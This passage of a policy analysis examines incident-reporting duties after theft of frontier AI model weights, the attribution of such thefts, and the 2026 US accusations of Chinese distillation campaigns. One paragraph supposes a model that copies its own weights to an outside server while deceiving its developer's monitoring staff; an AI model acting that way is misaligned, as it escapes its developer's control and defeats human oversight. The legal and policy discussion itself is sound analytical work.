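| CIRCIA, proposed rule | Yes, if the loss of confidentiality is substantial | No | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests |
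| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, in force | Yes, if it is important to investors | No | The company's decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | The SEC's public database | None |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### California's injury requirement

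The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only when it "results in death or bodily injury". An analysis by the California State Assembly uses the same wording. If a foreign laboratory copied A's most capable model and secretly used it for research, A would not have to tell California.

Even after an injury, A might not know that it had anything to report, because a stolen copy of its weights would run on machines that A can't see. If hackers shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, A would need to know that someone had stolen its weights, that the hackers had used the stolen copy, and that the attack had caused the death.

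The result can be different if the model itself copies the weights out. SB 53 separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and this clause doesn't require an injury. A would probably have to report the incident if its model copied its own weights to an outside server while deceiving A's monitoring staff, but not if a human spy took the same files.

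The act's whistleblower rules define an incident more broadly, so that a theft of weights counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". But this definition only helps decide which employees the rules protect, and does not add to what the company must report. A protected employee can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If A stays silent about a theft that has injured nobody, that alone does not breach the act.

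A theft could still put A in breach in other ways. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they protect unreleased weights and follow what they publish. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about those protections, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. So A may be able to keep quiet about a theft, but it could not safely say its protections had worked as promised if it knew they had failed.

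### How New York narrowed its law

The New York legislature first passed a broader act. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 version required large developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers had to report such a theft even if it had not killed or injured anyone.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same injury requirement,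 so the theft of a dangerous model no longer has to be reported if it injures no one.

Illinois followed in July with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which again requires a theft to be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. It is the first state act to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and cover each large developer's published safety practices, including how it secures unreleased weights. An auditor might therefore find a theft that the company never had to report.

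All three acts apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The acts may also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York acts prime targets for President Trump's effort to override state AI laws.

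California must produce yearly anonymised summaries of reported incidents, starting in January 2027. The summaries may omit weight thefts that occurred, because developers have to report only those that injure someone.

### The European and federal rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show they comply with the Act.

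The Code goes further than the Act's definition. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as exfiltration of its weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has a better argument than the signatories do that it need not report a theft that has harmed nobody.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required CISA to write a reporting rule for companies in critical infrastructure sectors, but the rule is not yet in force. An earlier version "sparked industry backlash", according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*, and CISA missed several deadlines. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 10 November, according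 to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the rule CISA proposed in 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organisations. It would probably cover a large AI developer as an information technology company. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that a reportable incident must "actually" jeopardise information or a computer system and have substantial effects. The theft of a frontier model should meet both tests as a loss of confidentiality, but a failed attempt would not.

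The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity disclosure rule applies to companies that file public reports with the commission, such as Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but not to private developers. A listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to publish the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business.

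### Developer A at three moments

To test these rules, suppose that A is a large, listed company in California that has signed the EU Code, and that nobody has been hurt. Suppose also that the New York, Illinois and CIRCIA rules are already in force, with the CIRCIA rule in its proposed form.

| Rules | Before any warning | After the classified warning (24%) | After a thorough search finds nothing (9%) |
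|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No report | No report | No report |
| EU Code | No report | Arguable | Probably no report |
| CIRCIA | No report | Probably no report | No report |
| SEC | No disclosure | No disclosure unless A concludes that a material incident occurred | No disclosure |

Before the warning, A knows only that a rival's model resembles its own, which does not amount to a reasonable belief in a theft.

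The warning matters most under the EU Code. A company could argue that 24% is too low for a "reasonable likelihood", while a regulator could reply that a one-in-four chance of losing a frontier model is too high to ignore. Under CIRCIA, A would probably have no duty to report at 24% but might have one at 49%. In its 2024 proposal, CISA accepted that a company may need some preliminary analysis before it can form a reasonable belief, but expected this to take hours rather than days. A search through months of storage logs could take much longer.

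If most of the logs have expired, finding nothing in the rest barely lowers the probability that a theft occurred, and whether the EU Code requires a report is almost as open to argument as before. A should record why it decided not to report, in case a regulator later questions the decision.

If the search found that someone had copied the full weights to an unknown server, A would have 72 hours to tell CISA and five days to tell the EU's AI Office. If it decided that the theft was material, it would also have four business days to tell investors. But it would not have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois, so the Californian office that handles AI incidents might never hear about it from A.

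### When the knowledge is classified

Secrecy and reporting duties conflict most when a classified briefing contains more than the tear line. Suppose the agency tells A's security chief, in a one-time briefing, that hackers have used A's stolen model in an attack that killed someone. Those facts could start the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, but the chief is not allowed to repeat them to either state's officials.

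The chief may not even be able to tell A's lawyers, who would normally decide whether to report. American courts generally treat what an employee learns on the job as known to the company. A could therefore be required to report a suspected theft even though nobody with the authority to file the report knows about it.

Federal law takes priority over state law, so a state could not punish A for keeping a secret that federal law forbids it to reveal. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The nondisclosure agreement the chief signed may not count as such a contract, because it binds the chief and not the company. The New York and Illinois acts have no exception for federal contracts, but federal law would still override them.

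That protects the secret but may not remove the duty to report. The states ask for little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. A could try to fill in the form without mentioning the agency's source. But if A's own records contain no sign of a theft, filing the form would itself suggest that somebody had told A about one.

The agency can prevent most of this trouble by deciding before the briefing what A may tell regulators. It could add an approved sentence to the tear line, or clear one of A's lawyers to hear the report. It could also brief a state official, since a 2010 executive order set up a programme to give state officials security clearances. The California and Illinois offices have emergency or homeland security duties, so they are more likely to employ someone with a clearance than New York's new office inside a financial regulator. A can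 also usually report what its own search finds, as long as the wording does not reveal the secret that prompted the search.

Reporting to a federal body is easier because some of its staff have clearances. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. Under the CIRCIA statute, CISA can question a company if information the government already holds suggests that the company failed to report an incident. So the government that warned A could later ask why A had not reported the theft.

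The SEC rule allows a delay only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, by up to a further 60. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied the call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and the company told investors in July. A separate SEC rule keeps classified information out of companies' filings.

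The EU has no comparable arrangement for American secrets. A could not give the AI Office the contents of a classified report without the US government's permission. The Code allows late reports in exceptional circumstances, which might cover A while it waits for permission. An agency that briefs a company with European customers should expect the company to ask for permission to share the report with the AI Office.

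### Would OpenAI have to report its 2023 breach today?

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees and the board about the breach that April.

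They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The laws now in force would probably not have changed that decision. The state acts would not have applied, because the hacker took know-how rather than weights and nobody was hurt. The SEC rule would not have applied either, because OpenAI was a private company. OpenAI has since signed the EU Code, but it is doubtful that a theft of messages about model design would count as a serious breach involving a model.

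CIRCIA is the most likely to make a difference once it takes effect. The loss of valuable design secrets could count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, whoever the hacker was. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach, CISA could have compared the hacker's methods and servers with those it knew from other break-ins. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but it decided without consulting the agencies best placed to recognise a foreign spy.

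If the hacker had copied the weights of a frontier model, the EU Code would now require a report, but California law would require one only if the theft had led to an injury.

### Where to set the trigger

The best argument for a low reporting threshold is that several weak clues can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a given rented server turns up in a developer's logs in a given month for an innocent reason. One developer would learn little from seeing it. But if six developers' logs are independent, the chance that the server turns up in at least three of them that month for innocent reasons is only about 1 in 50,000. An office that received reports from all six developers would have good reason to investigate such a match.

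The calculation has limits. Two developers that use the same cloud provider may see the same server for the same innocent reason. If the office compares 50,000 servers a month, it should also expect about one such match by chance.

The state reports would also be poorly suited to this work, even if the threshold for reporting were lower, because the acts do not require details such as server addresses. CISA is better placed because, as Mascellino reports, it has expanded its incident form with details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

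A low threshold for reporting also produces many false alarms. If six developers each had to report 200 unexplained transfers a year, the regulator would receive 1,200 reports, perhaps none of them about a real theft. Its staff might stop reading them carefully. Each report also increases the risk of a leak, which could harm a developer even if nothing had been stolen.

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reporting to have precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It would leave near-misses, false positives and other weak signals to voluntary sharing. Its member companies have tried voluntary sharing under a March 2025 agreement that covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats of unauthorised access to models, including technical signs of an attack.

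The Forum says that the first year led to concrete security improvements, but its brief gives no examples that an outsider could check. Its members would have to obey any stricter reporting law, so they have an interest in keeping any such law narrow. The agreement does not yet include the government or outside developers, though the Forum wants to add other developers and is exploring ways to share information with government.

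Its warning about mixing sharing with reporting is more persuasive. If B tells C about a suspicious server, C may then know enough to have a duty to report. C's lawyers might therefore prefer that C not hear from B or receive a classified briefing. A law could avoid this by starting the reporting deadline only when a company's own search supports the warning it received. The law would also need to set a time limit for the search, or a company could escape the duty by never looking.

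The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. Many months after Microsoft discovered the forged logins, it still did not know how hackers had obtained its signing key. A first report should therefore require only the known facts, and the three state acts already let developers correct their reports later.

A reporting rule can be precise without requiring an injury. "Unauthorised copying of a frontier model's full weights" is precise, and it should be rare enough not to flood regulators with reports. By the time a stolen model hurts someone, the developer's logs may have expired and the thief may have used the same security flaw against other companies.

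The right trigger also depends on who receives the report. A confidential report to an office with cleared staff does limited damage if it is wrong, so reasonable belief is a sensible trigger there. A public filing can move a share price within minutes, and a later correction can't undo the trades made in the meantime. CISA needs the report while the logs still exist, but investors can wait until the company has established that an incident occurred.

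## How much evidence a public accusation needs

A company that reports a theft to a regulator has to describe what happened on its own systems. A government has to establish much more if it publicly accuses a foreign laboratory, or the state behind it, and the accused will dispute the accusation.

Attribution can be technical, legal or political. Technical attribution connects an intrusion to particular machines, tools and people. Legal attribution applies a rule to those findings, for example to decide whether a state is responsible for a hacking group's actions. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone. A government may stay silent even when its analysts are sure who the hackers are, or blame a country even when no court would convict anyone.

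American law requires more evidence when the consequences are more serious. A jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, but a grand jury needs only probable cause to indict. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security. No comparable rule sets how much evidence the government needs before it accuses someone in a press release.

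### Four claims in one accusation

If officials say that a foreign state stole Developer A's weights and that a laboratory there is running them, they are making four claims, and each needs its own proof.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took the weights | A's logs show a full copy leaving for an unknown server | Who controlled the server |
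| A named group took them | The server, tools and habits match the group's earlier break-ins | Whom the group works for |
| A state directed the group | Orders, payments or officers who took part | Whether the laboratory received the files |
| The laboratory uses them | Its model's weights match A's, or an agency finds A's files running there | How the laboratory got them |

An accusation becomes less certain with each uncertain claim it depends on. Using invented numbers, suppose that, based on the logs, there is a 90% chance that a theft occurred. If it did, there is a 70% chance that the named group was responsible, and if the group was responsible, a 60% chance that the state gave the order. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%, so the accusation is probably wrong even though each step is more likely than not. In the Ding case, prosecutors proved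 the theft but not the link to a state.

### How analysts identify an attacker

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan published an influential model of attribution in 2015, in which investigators ask questions at three levels. At the tactical level, they ask how the intruder got in and what they did. At the operational level, they combine these details into a profile of the attacker, including how much skill and planning the attack took. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

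At Developer A, a tactical question would be which account opened the weight files. An operational question would be whether the intruder went straight to one unreleased model, which would suggest inside knowledge. A strategic question would be who wanted that model and had the chips to run it. Investigators move back and forth between these levels because an answer at one may cast doubt on an answer at another. For example, if the only suspect with a motive has never shown the skill the break-in required, they should recheck both findings.

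Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much time and money a government will spend. They also count communication as part of attribution. They argue that publishing details usually makes an attribution more credible and lets outsiders improve it, although an agency can lose sources as a result.

In 2018, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a short guide to attributing cyberattacks. Under the guide, analysts look at an attacker's tradecraft (habitual ways of working), infrastructure, malware and intent, and at reports from outside government. Tradecraft gets the most weight because people change their habits less easily than their tools. Analysts may be able to trace an attack to a country, to a device or online identity, or, hardest of all, to the person or organisation that directed it.

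Attackers can fake some of these clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that one of these features was fake, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government that had accused North Korea based on the malware alone would have blamed the wrong country.

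### What international law asks for

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". They added that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. But they wrote "should" rather than "must", and they did not say who has to see the evidence. A government could show its evidence privately to its allies or to the accused state and argue that it had substantiated the charge.

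The British government's position is that international law does not oblige a state to disclose the information behind an attribution, or to make every attribution public. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said this in 2018, and American and French officials have taken similar positions.

Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because officials knew about it. States also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights, but governments disagree about how far this duty applies to hacking.

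It is also unclear whether stealing weights would break international law, since no treaty generally forbids peacetime espionage. A government could therefore accuse a rival of the theft without claiming that it broke international law, and might then say that the UN experts' statement does not apply because it concerns "wrongful acts".

In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled on mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. It held that a victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state's exclusive control of its territory prevents it from getting direct proof, but that the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. Direct proof would be just as hard to get if stolen weights were in a foreign data centre, and a resemblance between two models would leave room for reasonable doubt.

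### Eichensehr's proposed standard

Kristen Eichensehr, an American law professor, proposed in 2020 that international law should require a government that publicly accuses a state to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. Governments could still choose whether to accuse anyone in public.

She has two main reasons. The first is that a wrong attribution can do serious harm, because states may use it to justify sanctions or other retaliation. The second is that reliable attributions build up a record of what states do in cyberspace, and international custom depends partly on that conduct. No one can rely on the record unless the accusations can be checked.

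The standard depends on what outsiders can check and does not set a probability. If an agency publishes the address of a hacker's server, a security firm can search its customers' records for that address and may confirm the link or find an innocent explanation. Outsiders cannot do this if the agency publishes only "we have high confidence".

Governments object that publishing evidence exposes their sources and helps hackers avoid repeating their mistakes. A strict rule might also lead governments to make fewer accusations, letting hackers escape blame for attacks that agencies had correctly attributed. Eichensehr's standard partly addresses these problems, because a government could cite a security firm's findings and keep its own sources secret. A government whose only evidence came from one irreplaceable source could still complain in private.

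The firms able to check an accusation may not be neutral or independent. Many are American, and some sell services to the government making the accusation. The accused state also has no duty to accept their findings. However, Chinese and Russian researchers can examine a published server address or piece of malware too, so publishing false evidence would be riskier than making an accusation without evidence.

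### Doubt after the Sony attack

On 24 November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its emails and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The theft was clear because the hackers had put the stolen data online.

On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said that the malware shared code with earlier North Korean malware, that the hackers had used some of the same infrastructure, and that the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies. It added that it could not share all its evidence because it had to protect its sources and methods.

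Several security researchers were not convinced, because hackers reuse each other's code and share compromised servers. The security firm Norse argued that a former Sony employee was involved. North Korea denied responsibility and offered to hold a joint investigation. These doubts were reasonable given only the public evidence.

In January 2015 James Comey, then director of the FBI, said the hackers had several times failed to hide their internet addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. This was more specific, but he did not publish the addresses. *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years. If so, the government had far better evidence than it had made public, but outsiders could not tell this from a weak case that officials had overstated.

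Security firms and then prosecutors added the next major evidence. In 2016 firms led by Novetta connected the malware to a long series of attacks by one group. In September 2018 the Justice Department unsealed a 179-page complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Investigators had searched about a thousand email and social media accounts and found links between accounts Park used at a North Korean front company and accounts the hackers used against Sony and other victims. In 2021 prosecutors announced an indictment that added two more men and placed all three in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency.

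The US government took almost four years to publish detailed evidence about a named person, and over six to charge three men as members of a particular agency. The documents make the FBI's original attribution much more credible. But the three men have never stood trial, so the indictment remains an allegation and no defence lawyer has tested the evidence.

### Anthropic's accusation in February 2026

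In the 2026 dispute over distillation, companies made the first accusations. On 23 February, Anthropic blamed three Chinese laboratories for the 16 million exchanges that Toner cited to the Senate, and said they had used fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

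Anthropic attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence" after comparing internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

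The MiniMax case also includes evidence of why MiniMax collected the answers. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the campaign's timing matched the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A laboratory testing a competitor's product might switch to a new version just as quickly, but it would hardly need 13 million exchanges to do the testing.

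DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are more ambiguous, because a laboratory could make that many to compare models. But Anthropic said that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers or write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes it more likely that the purpose was training.

Anthropic described its evidence without printing the account names or internet addresses, although it said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The one prompt it printed only approximates those it saw. It had some reason to withhold the details, which could have taught other distillers how to avoid detection. But outsiders had to trust a company that competes with the three laboratories and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

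### The White House memorandum in April

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum (NSTM-4) on distillation. According to Asia Times, he cited information that foreign entities "principally based in China" were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. He acknowledged that the resulting models do not fully match the originals' performance.

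The memorandum promised that the government would share intelligence about such campaigns with American developers. It was a nonbinding policy statement, and The Next Web noted that the administration announced no sanctions with it. Some headlines went further than Kratsios had. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* is a claim about the Chinese state, but in the quoted passages Kratsios accused only "entities" based mostly in China.

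### What the September advisory states and what it shows

The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A on 8 September. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The table shows how firmly the agencies stated their main claims and what support they published with those claims.

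| Claim | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The six companies took billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests | Fact | Lists of the models they queried and the skills they wanted |
| They used proxies and shared premium accounts to avoid restrictions | Fact | A general description of the methods |
| Distillation is the "core" of their development strategy | Fact | The campaigns' scale and sophistication |
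| DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading | Fact | A footnote to DeepSeek's own technical report |
| The Chinese government knew | "Likely" | No reasons given |

The agencies did not support their attribution with account names, server addresses or sample requests that would connect the activity to a particular company. They gave no separate count of requests or tokens for most of the companies. They also gave no confidence level for "likely", although intelligence analysts are supposed to explain the basis for such judgements.

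The agencies also did not explain how much of their information came from their own intelligence and how much from the developers' records. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further cases of distillation. ThePrint reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and called Alibaba's campaign the largest. If the agencies relied on Anthropic's logs, the two documents would count as one source. The two lists do differ, however, since the agencies did not name Xiaomi.

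The advisory also gives developers technical advice. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), signs of distillation include accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Such signs can help a developer find a distiller among its customers, but they don't help anyone else check that the distiller was, say, StepFun rather than some other heavy user.

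### Checking the advisory's details

Readers can check some of the details the agencies gave. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of both, but that would not explain how DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and it does not clear DeepSeek, but it suggests that nobody checked this passage carefully.

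The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it. Moonshot would not have needed a proxy or a false account to train on the model's answers, yet the agencies listed it alongside models that were available only through their developers' services.

DeepSeek's cost figure was also less misleading than the NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest. DeepSeek states in the technical report they cite that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies' criticism applies better to people who repeated the figure as the full cost of building the model. But if DeepSeek did pay for large amounts of output from American models, it did not say so in the report.

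The hardest claim to support is that distillation is the "core" of all six companies' strategies. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that, but a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in the last stages of training, so the volume proves little either way. The companies' training records, or an experiment comparing models trained with and without the distilled data, would be better evidence. Toner's Senate testimony is evidence against the claim.

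The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government. They said it "likely" knew of the campaigns, which would mean a 55–80% chance on the American scale, but they did not say it had ordered them. Even if it did know, that alone would not make the state legally responsible for what the companies did.

### China's reply and the summit

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis the next day. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also accused Washington of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests,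 according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

In most of this reply, the ministry defends distillation in general. The agencies had already accepted that the technique can be legitimate, and their complaint was about proxies, shared accounts and broken terms of use. In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not address any of these. The charge of double standards would be stronger if the American companies had also used false accounts, but the ministry named no such case. Many Chinese companies publish models with openly released weights, which can be distilled without false accounts.

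Beijing's complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had "provided no evidence". That is an exaggeration, since lists of models and methods are specific claims that someone could disprove, but outsiders could not use them to confirm who had sent the requests. The accused companies added little. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

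The timing made it easy to see the accusations as political. The advisory came out shortly before President Trump was due to host Xi Jinping at the White House, with AI likely to be on the agenda. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the April memorandum appeared a month before Trump's planned visit to Beijing. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that on the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

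The administration may have wanted an advantage in the talks, or the agencies may simply have finished their work in September. With two summits planned in one year, an accusation had a fair chance of coming shortly before one of them. The timing is not evidence of whether the companies distilled the models, but it lets the accused government explain the charge as a negotiating tactic. Published evidence would have made that explanation less persuasive.

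### Why stolen weights would be harder to prove in public

Distillation leaves records with the developer whose model is being copied. Every question and answer passes through the developer's service or a cloud provider, and is tied to an account, a payment method and a time. The developer can publish some of these records without revealing an intelligence source. Several developers may also see the same operators, as Anthropic said happened in some of its cases, so they can check each other's findings.

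When a laboratory runs stolen weights on its own machines, the developer has no record of their use. The developer's best evidence is a log of the original copying, and even a complete log may trace the weights only as far as a rented server.

| Claim | Public evidence of distillation | Public evidence of weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took something | Requests in the developer's records | Transfer logs, if they survive |
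| A named group took it | Accounts, payments and request data | Servers and tools that match earlier break-ins |
| A state directed it | Usually secret intelligence | Usually secret intelligence |
| The rival uses it | Timing, similar answers | A weight comparison, if the rival's weights are available |

In the invented case, publishing the detail about A's codename would impress readers but might identify the agency's source. Without it, the only public evidence would be a resemblance between two models. A laboratory accused on that basis could deny everything, and nobody outside could tell whether it was lying. The six companies in the September advisory, by contrast, would at least have recognised which of their activities the agencies meant.

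A weight comparison could be strong public evidence if the accused laboratory released its model openly. But to repeat the comparison, other researchers would also need A's weights, which A is trying to keep secret. A could publish a small part of one layer, or let an independent laboratory compare the full files under a confidentiality agreement. Chinese readers might not trust a laboratory chosen by A or Washington. In 2017 RAND researchers proposed an international consortium of independent experts, without government members, to attribute major cyberattacks. Such a body could compare the weights, but governments have not agreed to let one settle these disputes.

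A developer that has planted a secret question and answer in its model can also prepare public proof. Before any theft, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the pair, a short code that reveals neither but would not match a different pair. If a rival's model later gives the secret answer, the developer can reveal the pair, and anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published. The rival could retrain or withdraw its model once the developer reveals the question, so independent witnesses would have to record the model's answer before then.

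Even a perfect match would support only the claim that the laboratory's model derives from A's weights. The laboratory might have bought the files from criminals or received them from a former employee of A. A government with a match and one untested source could support an accusation that the laboratory is using A's weights, but not that a foreign state stole them.

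## What to tell developers and the public when the evidence is inconclusive

A government that doesn't have enough evidence to accuse anyone publicly still has to decide whom to tell about its suspicion. The developer whose weights may have been stolen needs to know in time to save its logs. Legislators may want to check the intelligence agency's reasoning, and investors and allied governments may be making plans that a theft would disrupt.

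The table lists six options, from the least open to the most open. An agency can combine them.

| Option | What it makes possible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The agency can keep watching without alerting anyone | A's logs expire and a thief may stay inside |
| Tell the suspected victim alone | A can search its logs and protect its next model | A leak or a sudden reaction exposes the source |
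| Tell all exposed developers | They can fix the flaw the thief used | Competitors guess who the victim is |
| Tell legislators and allies in confidence | They can question the judgement and add their own evidence | Someone leaks the claim or exploits it politically |
| Publish a warning about methods | Any company can check its own systems | The thief reads it too |
| Publish the suspicion, with its likelihood and confidence level | Everyone can take it into account | The suspicion is wrong, or people repeat it without the caveats |

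Governments can be right to stay silent for a short time. If the CIA's source expects to see the laboratory's storage system next week, waiting until then could turn a vague warning into a precise one. The wait does little harm if A keeps its logs for a year, but if A keeps them for only 90 days, the last useful records may expire during that week.

### Should the agency tell the suspected victim early?

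The argument for an early warning has four premises:

1. A can still limit its loss.
2. A's logs can help settle whether a theft happened.
3. A false alarm costs less than the loss that a true warning would prevent.
4. The agency can protect its source.

A can't get the stolen weights back, but if the thief still has access, A can shut them out before they take the next model. Even if the thief has gone, A can use its own copy of the model to look for software flaws that the laboratory could find with the stolen copy, and ask vendors to fix them. A warning helps least when the thief was an employee who has since left and the model is already out of date.

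A's logs can move the estimate a long way even if they don't settle the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds traces in half of real thefts. In 5% of cases without a theft, it finds something that looks like a trace, such as a backup that nobody can explain. At the agency's higher estimate of 49%, the odds of theft before the search are 18 to 19. Bayes' rule then gives two possible results:

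Traces found: (18 ÷ 19) × (50 ÷ 5) = 9.5, or a probability of about 90%

Nothing found: (18 ÷ 19) × (50 ÷ 95) = 0.5, or a probability of about 33%

If the agency starts from 24%, finding traces would raise its estimate to about 76%, and finding none would lower it to about 14%. From either starting point, the company would probably act differently depending on what the search found. But the agency should expect most searches to find nothing. Even if it starts from 49%, the chance that this search finds traces is only about 27%.

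In 2011, after a pump failed at a water utility in Illinois, a state intelligence centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had hacked the utility's control system. The report leaked and became national news. According to *Wired*, the login belonged to a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday in Russia, months before the pump failed. Nobody had called him before the centre sent out its report, though one call could have prevented the false alarm.

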